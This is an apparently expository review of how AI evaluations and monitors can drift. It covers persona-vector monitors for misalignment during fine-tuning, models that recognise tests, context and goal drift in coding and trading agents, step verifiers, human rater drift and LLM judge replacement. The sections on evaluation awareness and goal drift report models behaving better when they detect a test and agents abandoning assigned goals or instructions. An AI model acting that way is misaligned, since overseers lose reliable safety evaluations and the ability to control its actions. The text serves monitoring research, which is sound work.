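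$$d=\frac{\bar h^+-\bar h^-}{\lVert\bar h^+-\bar h^-\rVert}.$$

The drift in that trait after fine-tuning is $(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})\cdot d$, where $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations before and after fine-tuning and $d$ is the trait's direction. For example, with two activations, averages of (3, 4) and (0, 0) give the direction (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the average activations by (−1, −0.5), the honesty reading changes by −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.

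Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from a plain description of the trait. The reading along the vector at the end of a prompt predicts how strongly the next reply will show the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), adding such a direction to a model's activations made the model misaligned and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment, so the direction causally affects behaviour.

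Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that combines readings of seven traits, including harmlessness, power-seeking and sycophancy. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded a reading for each trait. A program trained on earlier fine-tuning runs used these readings to predict a misalignment rate and raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. On three new training sets, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous stages (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). For comparison, the team built a monitor that used a single persona vector for "evil". It missed 3.7% of dangerous stages and raised false alarms on 25.5% of safe ones.

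The method gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misbehaviour four times, at the same stage 16 times and afterwards four times. It also depended on calibration. The same type of monitor missed every dangerous stage when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it still missed 16% of them after recalibration. The method also failed to detect models that were already misaligned when training began.

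Kaplan ran this team's code on his own models with reasoning off. For Qwen, at doses of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, the power-seeking reading reached 20%, 49%, 71% and 94% of its full shift, and self-interest drift without reasoning reached 11%, 35%, 71% and 84%. The two measures agree well enough to support his conclusion that the model had learned the harmful tendency and that reasoning kept it out of the answers.

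A large shift in one activation reading doesn't prove harm, just as detecting fine-tuning in the test of Llama endpoints didn't. Training on correct advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading by about twice the additional shift from harmful content. Comparing a model with a matched one trained on harmless data helps to show whether a shift reflects harm. Nghiem and colleagues also found large shifts after harmless training, but the pattern across all seven traits still separated harmless from dangerous runs.

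Customers of a closed model can't read its activations, but if the service lets them switch off reasoning, they can get much of the same information by running their probe set with and without it.

### Models that recognise a test

A probe set is reliable only if the model treats its prompts like ordinary requests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass without being safe.

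*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from 2025. Needham and colleagues found that the best of nine leading models distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Li and colleagues then gave 12 newer models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked them which were tests. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the newest model did best. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

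Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates how often it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in the activations of six open models that separated test prompts from real ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign of awareness, and the activation reading barely predicted which replies did. Anthropic likewise states in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model often recognises tests without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues also describe an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. In its card for the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports significantly more such mentions than in earlier models.

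Whether recognition changes behaviour is less clear:

- *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and received inflated safety scores.
- *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared reasoning that included a remark about a safety test with the same reasoning cut off before the remark. The remark raised refusals by about 4 points, while a remark about a test of ability had no clear effect.
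- *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%, and another that found little effect on behaviour.

These studies may be measuring different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that most of the measures were not correlated with each other.

If a model behaves better in tests by the same amount before and after an update, comparing the two versions would partly cancel the effect, as it does a judge's bias. But a new version that recognises more tests could look safer even if it treats users the same as before. In Kaplan's study, Qwen's output mentioned that it was being tested in response to 11–15% of questions before and after the medical training, but in response to 34% after training on risky financial advice.

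Two LLM judges rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7, on average, for how likely they were to come from a test. Among the self-interest questions, he found no relation between a question's rating and the amount of drift on it. This is only mildly reassuring, because nearly all the questions resembled tests and he had no real users' questions for comparison. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI now does before a release, would make the test harder for a model to recognise.

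## Drift within long coding-agent sessions

A coding agent's behaviour can change within a session even if its weights, settings and software stay the same. The model reads the conversation so far before each action, and after hours of work that conversation can contain thousands of messages, files and test results. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) measures how such a history affects a model's manner and its compliance with simple format instructions. Its benchmark, ContextEcho, uses 57 sessions that 29 people donated from their own work with Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent.

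### Real sessions and filler

A question asked in the middle of a session could affect everything after it. Ding and colleagues therefore copy the conversation at a chosen point, ask one question in the copy and throw the copy away. They put each question to the same model after different histories:

- **Real session:** about 30,000 characters of the conversation up to that point.
- **Filler:** meaningless text of the same length, with the same pattern of turns.
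- **Real session with a reminder:** the same conversation, followed by a short exchange that tells the model it is an AI assistant without preferences and demonstrates a one-line reply.

Comparing the real session with filler separates the effects of the session's content and its length. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had almost the same effect as the real session, so the cause seems to be agent work in general rather than the details of one project.

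The main comparison covers 23 models at 12 points in one Claude Code session, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. Most of the models continued a conversation Claude had written, so the results partly measure how readily a model imitates another model's style.

### Probes, format checks and a fingerprint

The judge-scored probes are 25 questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores each reply from 0, for a personal opinion without hedging, to 3, for disclaiming preferences. The main results use the five questions closest to coding. A lower score means a change in manner that many programmers would not mind.

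The rule-based checks need no judge. In the main check, the model must return a single bash command (a command-line instruction) with no introduction or formatting. A program checks whether the reply follows this rule and measures its length.

The fingerprint describes each reply to a probe with six numbers:

- hedging phrases per 100 characters
- phrases of personal opinion per 100 characters
- whether the reply names a definite choice without hedging
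- the number of long dashes
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the logarithm of the length

For example, "I don't have personal preferences." has 34 characters and one hedging phrase, which gives a hedging density of 2.9. "My favourite is Python." has a hedging density of zero and counts as a definite choice.

### Where the instruments agreed and disagreed

After the real session, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower on the probes than after filler. On purely factual questions, such as 7 times 8, 21 of the 22 models tested showed no difference. The table shows the results for four Claude models. The compliance figures cover three sessions, and the other figures cover one.

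| Model | Fall in probe score | Fall in format compliance | Median reply length, compared with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 52.9 points | 2.3 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 | 20.3 points | 6.8 times |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 37.9 points | 7.5 times |
| Opus 4.1 | −0.05 | 17.5 points | 7.9 times |

Opus 4.1 showed no drift on the probes, but it followed the format less often and wrote much longer replies. Its probe score was only 0.88 after filler, so it had little room to fall. Models from other companies mostly did the opposite, scoring lower on the probes but still passing the format check, although several wrote far longer replies. The history made no difference to Sonnet 4.6 when the instruction specified the exact output, such as one word or a given piece of data.

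The fingerprint results were consistent with the judge's scores. The combination of features that varied most across 600 replies explained 35% of their variation, and the judge more often scored replies at one end of it as drifted. This is useful evidence against a fault in the judge, but the two measures overlap by design, since the list of hedging phrases includes "as an AI" and "I don't have", which also raise a reply's score under the rubric.

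A second judge, GPT-5, gave the same score as Sonnet 4.6 to 61% of 190 replies and was within one point on 94%. With only five replies per history, the judges disagreed about whether Haiku 4.5 had drifted (0.80 against −0.20). With 125, their scores fell by 0.90 and 0.82. For DeepSeek V3, both judges' scores rose by a full point in the smaller sample but fell by about half a point in the larger one. Agreement between judges doesn't make a small sample reliable, because both score the same few replies.

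Even across all 57 sessions, judges disagreed on the direction of Sonnet 5's drift. Sonnet 4.6 measured a drift of 0.165 points in the newer model, while a GPT judge measured −0.116. The consensus of five judges was 0.037, about 1% of the scale. All five ranked Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the drift. In September 2026, Sonnet 4.6 measured a fall of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost none for GPT-6 Astra.

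### Drift that starts early

The change was rarely gradual. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 points lower after a single agent step, and Sonnet 4.6 reached the same gap between steps 5 and 25. Across all sessions, the gap shrank slightly as work continued. Compaction, in which the agent replaces old conversation with a summary, changed the gap by only −0.03 points on average. A monitor that used the start of each session as its reference would therefore miss most of this drift. A fresh chat or filler is a better reference.

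The reminder raised Sonnet 5's score from 1.54 to 2.91, but it nearly gives away the answers by stating that the model has no aesthetic preferences. An exchange with the same structure about converting units raised the score to 2.00. On four stricter output formats, compliance rose from 82% to 90% with the reminder and to 89% with the unit conversions. In most of the failures, the output was correct but enclosed in formatting marks, which also made GPT-4's code fail in June 2023.

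The same history can also help an agent. Ding and colleagues had three models resume the session at up to 25 different points and compared the details of their next tool call, such as a file name, with the original. All three matched the original better after the real history than after an unrelated session. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.32 when the next step continued the same type of task and 0.02 when it did not. The researchers therefore attribute the gain to useful information in the history rather than to drift. The comparison left out failed calls. If these are scored as zero, the gain is significant for only one model.

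### Why agents are harder to monitor than single replies

An agent's steps depend on one another. If the agent opens the wrong file, the next ten steps may all be wrong for the same reason. With ten calls per task and a correlation of 0.2 between calls in the same task, 1,000 tool calls provide about as much information as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 360 independent calls.

Tasks also differ in length. If half of the tasks take 5 calls and half take 50, the long tasks supply 91% of the calls. A test that pools all calls mostly reflects the long tasks, and it can raise an alarm just because users submit more of them. Counting each task once avoids this.

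The same outcome can also be reached by different paths. Suppose a team tracks an agent that fixes bugs:

| | File reads per task | Searches | Edits | Test runs | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Agent searches before reading | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 80% |
| Agent edits the wrong function | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 60% |

A distributional test on tool calls flags the harmless new search habit and misses the wrong edits. Tracking task success catches the wrong edits without flagging the search habit, but only after each task ends, and it doesn't show whether the agent followed other instructions along the way.

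### Drift away from the assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. Four models managed the portfolio of a simulated investment firm. Their goal, set in the system prompt, was either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. They then received news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no order to change. The two goals required different stocks, so an agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

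The drift score compares each run under pressure with a run without it. If an agent normally spends 80% of its budget on stocks that fit its goal but 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures failure to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits ended with scores of 0.51 to 0.93, and agents told to cut emissions ended with scores of 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic prompt significantly reduced drift in every case, but it was less effective when agents first had to pursue profits temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 trading quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its goal even after 64. Agents failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

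To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of replies replaced. They conclude that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not significant.

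In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Under pressure alone, these models showed almost no drift in 30 quarters. The researchers then had them take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the goal. In the longest test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten quarters. Most of the others started buying the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. When a team switches models in the middle of a task, a new model that passed a test from a clean start may still continue its predecessor's mistakes.

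In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 12 requests in random order. A standing instruction favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, and comments in the code contained arguments against it. A program checked whether the agent had obeyed by searching its code for a pattern. When the instruction was to skip a security check for speed, GPT-5 mini obeyed in every run at first but disobeyed in all ten by the ninth request. It rarely disobeyed the opposite instruction.

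An LLM judge that looked for deliberate violations confirmed this result, but the two evaluators disagreed elsewhere. When the instruction was to write passwords into the code and no comments argued against it, the pattern search found a growing number of violations by GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1. The judge did not classify them as deliberate, so the agents may have failed to follow the instruction by mistake. Saebo and colleagues consider the pattern search more reliable, though it can't distinguish deliberate violations from mistakes.

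Goal drift is not always harmful. GPT-5 mini broke its instruction by adding a security check. In a hospital simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent was told to put insured patients first, so prioritising the sickest patients counted as drift. Goal drift scores measure whether an agent followed its instructions, so a team still has to decide whether those instructions were good.

### Turning step scores into an alarm

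A verifier is an evaluator that scores an agent's work after every step, usually to estimate whether the run will succeed. Stopping a run at the first low score makes a false alarm more likely the longer the run is, just as repeating a test at the 5% significance level every day makes one more likely over time.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, give a method that controls the false-alarm rate over a whole run, whatever its length. It starts with a few hundred finished runs whose outcomes are known. From some of these, it learns to estimate the probability $g_t$ that a run will succeed given its first $t$ scores. If $\pi$ is the overall share of successful runs, the evidence of failure is

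$$M_t=\frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

This estimates how many times as likely the scores are in a failing run as in a successful one. If 60% of runs succeed and this run's chance of success has dropped to 30%, the estimate is (0.7/0.3) × (0.6/0.4) = 3.5. Because $g_t$ uses the whole sequence of scores, the steps don't have to be independent.

With exact probabilities, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and a limit of 10 would keep false alarms to 10%. The estimated probabilities can be wrong, so the method sets the limit using the highest value of $M_t$ reached in each of a set of other successful runs. For a 10% false-alarm rate, it allows 9% for false alarms and 1% for an unlucky calibration sample. This takes at least 49 successful runs. With 49, the limit is the highest of their values, and it is too low only if all 49 values fall within the lowest 91% of such values for successful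 runs. The probability of that is $0.91^{49}$, just under 1%.

The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's scores with a simple cutoff | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence with a limit from e-process theory | 41% | 84% |
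| Verifier's scores with a calibrated limit | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Stopping runs early saves computation but discards some correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs with E-valuator cut token use by 16% and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on question answering and mathematics, not on long coding sessions.

The false-alarm rate applies to each run separately, so a 10% rate can mean 100 false alarms in 1,000 successful runs. The rate holds only while successful runs resemble those used for calibration. If the tasks, the agent or the verifier changes, the team has to label new runs and set the limit again.

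### Checking role, goal and evidence

A verifier that checks each step separately can miss a run in which every step looks reasonable but the agent has left its task. For example, an agent asked to correct one setting might go on to review the whole configuration. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a monitor that checks whether the agent stays within its permitted role, still pursues the user's goal and has evidence for its claims. A language model describes each step in a fixed form, and a formula turns the descriptions into three scores. The formula also adds up deviations over time, so many small ones can trigger an alarm even when no single step would.

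The team tested it on 248 constructed runs involving desktop tasks, financial reports and clinical records. When GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B described the steps, the F1 score was above 93% in all three areas. This score combines the share of drifting runs found with the share of alarms that were correct. At least 95.8% of normal runs caused no alarm. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B also raised few false alarms and detected drift in desktop and financial tasks, but was weaker on clinical runs where the agent's claims lacked evidence.

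All three models had trouble detecting agents that only appeared to make progress or continued after finishing. The F1 score for these runs ranged from 0% to 98.4%, with a median of 18.2%. GPT-4o had the best result on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that a task is complete. In financial and clinical work, the agent mostly reads and reasons, so unnecessary checking looks much like careful checking. He and colleagues argue that changing the alarm threshold can't solve this, and that the software around the agent would have to record when each part of a task is complete.

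## Human raters whose standards change

Many of the methods above depend on human labels. A hospital needs doctors' diagnoses to measure a classifier's error rate, and a team with an LLM judge needs people to check some of its scores. But people change how they score, so their labels can drift while the outputs stay the same. The longest record of this comes from examinations, where many readers mark thousands of essays and a student's grade should not depend on who read the essay or when.

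### Severity, halo and rater drift

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines severity as a rater's systematic tendency to score low or high relative to a reference. Halo is a correlation between a rater's scores for different qualities that is stronger than any real connection between those qualities. For example, a rater who enjoys an essay's style may also give it high marks for evidence it doesn't contain. Halo makes it harder to find a fault by scoring each quality separately, because a decline in one quality also lowers the scores for the others.

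Rater drift is judge drift in a person. Suppose experts have given five essays the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a reader who used to agree with them marks the same essays again a week later:

| Change in the reader | New scores | Mean | Exact matches with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 5 of 5 |
| More severe | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 of 5 |
| Less accurate | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 3.0 | 1 of 5 |
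| Avoids the ends of the scale | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 1 of 5 |

The mean shows only the change in severity. The match rate falls in all three cases but doesn't distinguish them, which is why the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* argues that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of inaccuracy.

### The many-facet Rasch model

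In practice, readers mostly mark different essays, so a low average may come from a severe reader or from weak essays. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, separates the two. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) gives it in this form:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of essay $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ how hard it is to get from score $c$ to the next one. All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. One extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher score by $e$ (about 2.7).

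The simplest case has two raters, Anna and Ben, who only pass or fail each essay. With one criterion and one threshold, $\delta$ and $\tau$ are constants and can be set to zero. Anna's odds of passing essay $i$ are then $e^{\theta_i-\rho_A}$ and Ben's are $e^{\theta_i-\rho_B}$. If they mark independently, the two ways in which they can disagree have the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{Anna passes, Ben fails})}{P(\text{Ben passes, Anna fails})}=\frac{e^{\theta_i-\rho_A}}{e^{\theta_i-\rho_B}}=e^{\rho_B-\rho_A}.$$

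The essay's quality cancels out, so the ratio is the same for good and bad essays. Suppose Anna and Ben mark the same 100 essays. They agree on 64, Anna alone passes 27, and Ben alone passes 9. Anna's odds of passing an essay are therefore about 27/9 = 3 times Ben's, and Ben is more severe by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 logits.

They then mark separate piles. Anna passes 70% of hers and Ben passes 60% of his, but Ben had the better pile by Anna's standard. His 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. Anna's odds for the same pile would be three times as high, or 4.5, which is a pass rate of 82%. This assumes that the essays in Ben's pile are of similar quality. The correction also depends on the estimated factor of 3, which has a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 6.4 with 36 disagreements. The model could not have compared Anna and Ben if they had marked no essays in common and no third rater had marked essays from both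 piles.

The usual versions of the model give each rater a single severity for the whole period. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) treats this as a weakness, because raters may change during an assessment and the essays they have just read may influence the next score. A simpler way to look for drift is to fit the model separately to each period and compare. *An Example of Grader Consistency using the Multi-Facet Model* does this with

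$$z=\frac{C_1-C_2}{\sqrt{S_1^2+S_2^2}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are a grader's severity in two periods and $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the standard errors. If a grader goes from 0.4 to 0.9 logits with standard errors of 0.15 and 0.20, $z$ is −2.0, just beyond the usual limit of 1.96. A body that tests 50 graders this way needs a limit of about 3.3 after a Bonferroni correction, so this change would not count.

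Graders can differ widely in severity. Over three administrations of the examination in that example, the severity of graders who took part in all three ranged from about −2 to +1.5 logits, so the most lenient grader's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were roughly 30 times those of the most severe. Other groups of graders differ much less. In one set of English essays that Sunkavalli examined, two trained raters differed by about 1% of the score range, far less than the LLM judges did.

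### What examination records show

Engelhard and Myford (2003), in *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition*, analysed the 1999 essays from an exam that American school students take for college credit. They found that some readers marked more severely than others. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used data from the 2002 exam to look for changes during the marking. Some readers' accuracy changed significantly as marking progressed, while others changed how they used the scale's categories. A chart of each reader's average could miss both kinds of change, as the five-essay example shows.

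Over longer periods, a rater's past scoring is a poor guide to their future scoring. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed a large group of raters of a national English writing exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so they were difficult, though not impossible, to predict from one administration of the exam to the next.

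Changes in raters' standards can still have little effect on students' results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* covers three administrations between 2016 and 2018. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly more severe for short English answers. For essays, it became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on scales of 432 to 582 points.

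This is good evidence that a well-run programme can control drift, although it comes from a company that scores tests. It is less reassuring for AI evaluation because changes in opposite directions partly cancel in a total score, whereas a team that tracks one trait, such as the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, would see all of that trait's drift.

### Seeded scripts and rescored scripts

The Rasch model can measure raters against one another, but it needs a fixed reference to detect a shift in the whole group. If every rater becomes half a logit more severe, every $\rho$ rises by 0.5, and the scores are the same as if every essay were half a logit worse.

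Examination bodies get this fixed point from benchmark essays that experts have already scored. They mix these essays with new ones and compare each reader's scores with the experts'. The average difference measures severity, and the average absolute difference measures accuracy. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007) used benchmark essays to look for changes in severity, accuracy and the use of individual categories. A few essays per reader are enough to establish only large shifts. If a reader's differences from the experts have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, 20 benchmark essays can establish a shift only if it is larger than about 0.35 points. Readers should also not be able to recognise the benchmark essays, or they may take more care over them, much as a language model may behave better when it detects a test.

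Supervisors also reread some of the essays. In English Plus' *Reflections on the 2021 English Literature AP Reading*, a table leader responsible for eleven readers describes a target of rereading 10% of the table's essays, to encourage readers and correct them where needed. This can catch one reader who strays from the others, but a leader whose own standard has shifted along with the table's won't notice the shift.

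To compare two years, this year's raters can rescore last year's essays. Suppose the average score fell from 3.4 last year to 3.2 this year, an apparent decline. If this year's raters give last year's essays an average of 3.1, they are 0.3 points stricter than last year's raters. By last year's standard, the new essays would average about 3.5, an improvement of 0.1. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* applied a more elaborate version of this method to a statewide reading and writing test, with samples of about 1,200 students in the first year and 2,000 in the second, and found that comparisons that ignored the change in raters could be misleading.

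Exam bodies can avoid rescoring by linking two years through raters who mark in both. This works only if each rater is equally severe in both years, and the record from 2002 to 2014 suggests that many are not.

### Correcting the people who rate AI outputs

People who rate AI outputs often have less training and supervision than exam readers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* that AI companies hire many of these raters through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects. Rater groups can be small, so a few unusual raters can noticeably change the results.

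They applied the Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had published with a 2020 study of summarization. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, most of them language models. Even on factual accuracy, where agreement was strongest, two raters differed by more than a point in 22.6% of cases. Three raters were mostly severe and three were consistently lenient. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale. This habit can be detected because this version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds $\tau$.

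T5 had the highest raw average score of the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of these two had ranked third among the language models by raw average. Its raters, including Rater 10, had scored severely and kept to the middle of the scale, and correcting for this raised its position.

The rater profiles are more convincing than the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a single model for all the sources. Separate fits may not share a zero point, which may partly account for differences in estimated quality between sources. Many summaries also had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept and recommend three to five raters per output, with enough overlap to link all the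 raters. Engelhard, in *Differential Rater Functioning*, is cautious about routine statistical adjustments for rater severity.

### People who revise their criteria while grading

Corrections for severity assume that raters are all trying to apply the same standard, but people judging a new kind of output may still be working out what the standard is. This happened in a 2024 study of EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for LLM outputs. Nine practitioners who build LLM products used it to check whether GPT-3.5 Turbo had correctly extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, had the user grade some outputs, and chose the checks that best matched the grades.

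Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require it only of most items. EvalGen's developers call this criteria drift. They also describe a circular problem, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to discover their criteria.

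In criteria drift, a rater revises a criterion and so changes what the right score is, which is closer to concept change. This differs from fatigue, where the rater still has the old standard but applies it badly, which is judge drift. The revised standard may be better, because it covers faults that nobody anticipated, or it may be worse. A rater who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that the original rule was too strict, or may have become used to the model's mistakes. Someone who hasn't seen the outputs could help decide by asking what the product's users need.

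Either kind of change distorts a chart of scores. Suppose a grader passes 60% of the first 50 outputs under "all" and 80% of the next 50 under "most". The apparent 20-point improvement may come entirely from the new rule. To check, the grader can regrade the first 50, mixed with later outputs and with the old grades hidden. If the changed grades are all on outputs with one or two items that aren't proper nouns, the new rule explains them, and the team should record the rule and use the new grades for both batches. If the changes follow no rule the grader can state, they are more likely inconsistency, and a third round would probably produce different changes.

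Forcing grades to be consistent can hide changes in a rater's standards. One participant in the EvalGen study twice gave a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. Those grades would look stable on a chart but would not reflect the participant's opinion.

The study was small and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it shows how quickly people revise their criteria at the start of a project, but not whether they keep revising them after months of grading.

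### Raters who use language models

Human raters may also use a language model to produce their labels. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to write summaries.

A newer estimate of AI use differs greatly between marketplaces. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid people in July and August 2025 to answer a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a site popular with academics, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. These samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 2–19% and 70–93%.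 Xu and Malkin had no proof of who had used a model. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

It is difficult to stop crowd workers from using AI. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific users to avoid it, the number of suspected users fell from four to none, which could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Researchers may also overlook AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing LLM-generated responses, but the share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience.

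These figures all concern written answers. Choosing a score from 1 to 5 takes less effort, so raters have less reason to use a model, but it is also harder to detect when they do. Even a moderate change in how often they use one would look like drift. If people would give a set of outputs 3.4 on average and a language model would give them 4.0, the average rises by 0.24 points when the share of scores copied from the model goes from 10% to 50%. If raters use the same model as the LLM judge that their labels are supposed to check, the team is partly comparing the judge with itself.

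Higher agreement between raters would then be a poor sign of quality. In the drone survey, suspected LLM answers to an open question resembled one another more than the other answers did, with an average similarity of 0.535 compared with 0.347. An ordinary comprehension question still helped find careless participants, since 67.4% of suspected LLM users answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current chatbots answer that question easily, so Xu and Malkin suspect that these participants used a model for the writing and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves.

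## LLM judges replaced by newer versions

An LLM judge's ratings can change suddenly when a team or its supplier installs a newer model, even though the judge doesn't get tired or revise its criteria halfway through a batch. Guo (2026) reports in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that Anthropic alone released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026.

In two larger studies, old and new judges scored the same texts. The researchers preregistered the main analyses, writing down their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data.

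### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli had 12 language models from four companies mark 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English school essays. Each model marked each essay three times. Human evaluators on public correction websites had already scored the Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000.

The judges differed in severity, as human raters do. On average, Llama 3.3 70B gave scores 30 points higher than the human evaluators did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 189 points lower. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it would not change if a judge took 100 points off every essay. The 12 judges would look nearly equivalent to a team that compared them by correlation alone, although many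 essays would pass with one judge and fail with another.

Five pairs of judges each consisted of an older and a newer model from the same company. The table shows how each replacement changed the average score, the distance from the human average, and weighted kappa, a measure of agreement.

| Old → new judge | Change in average score | Distance from human average | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
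| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
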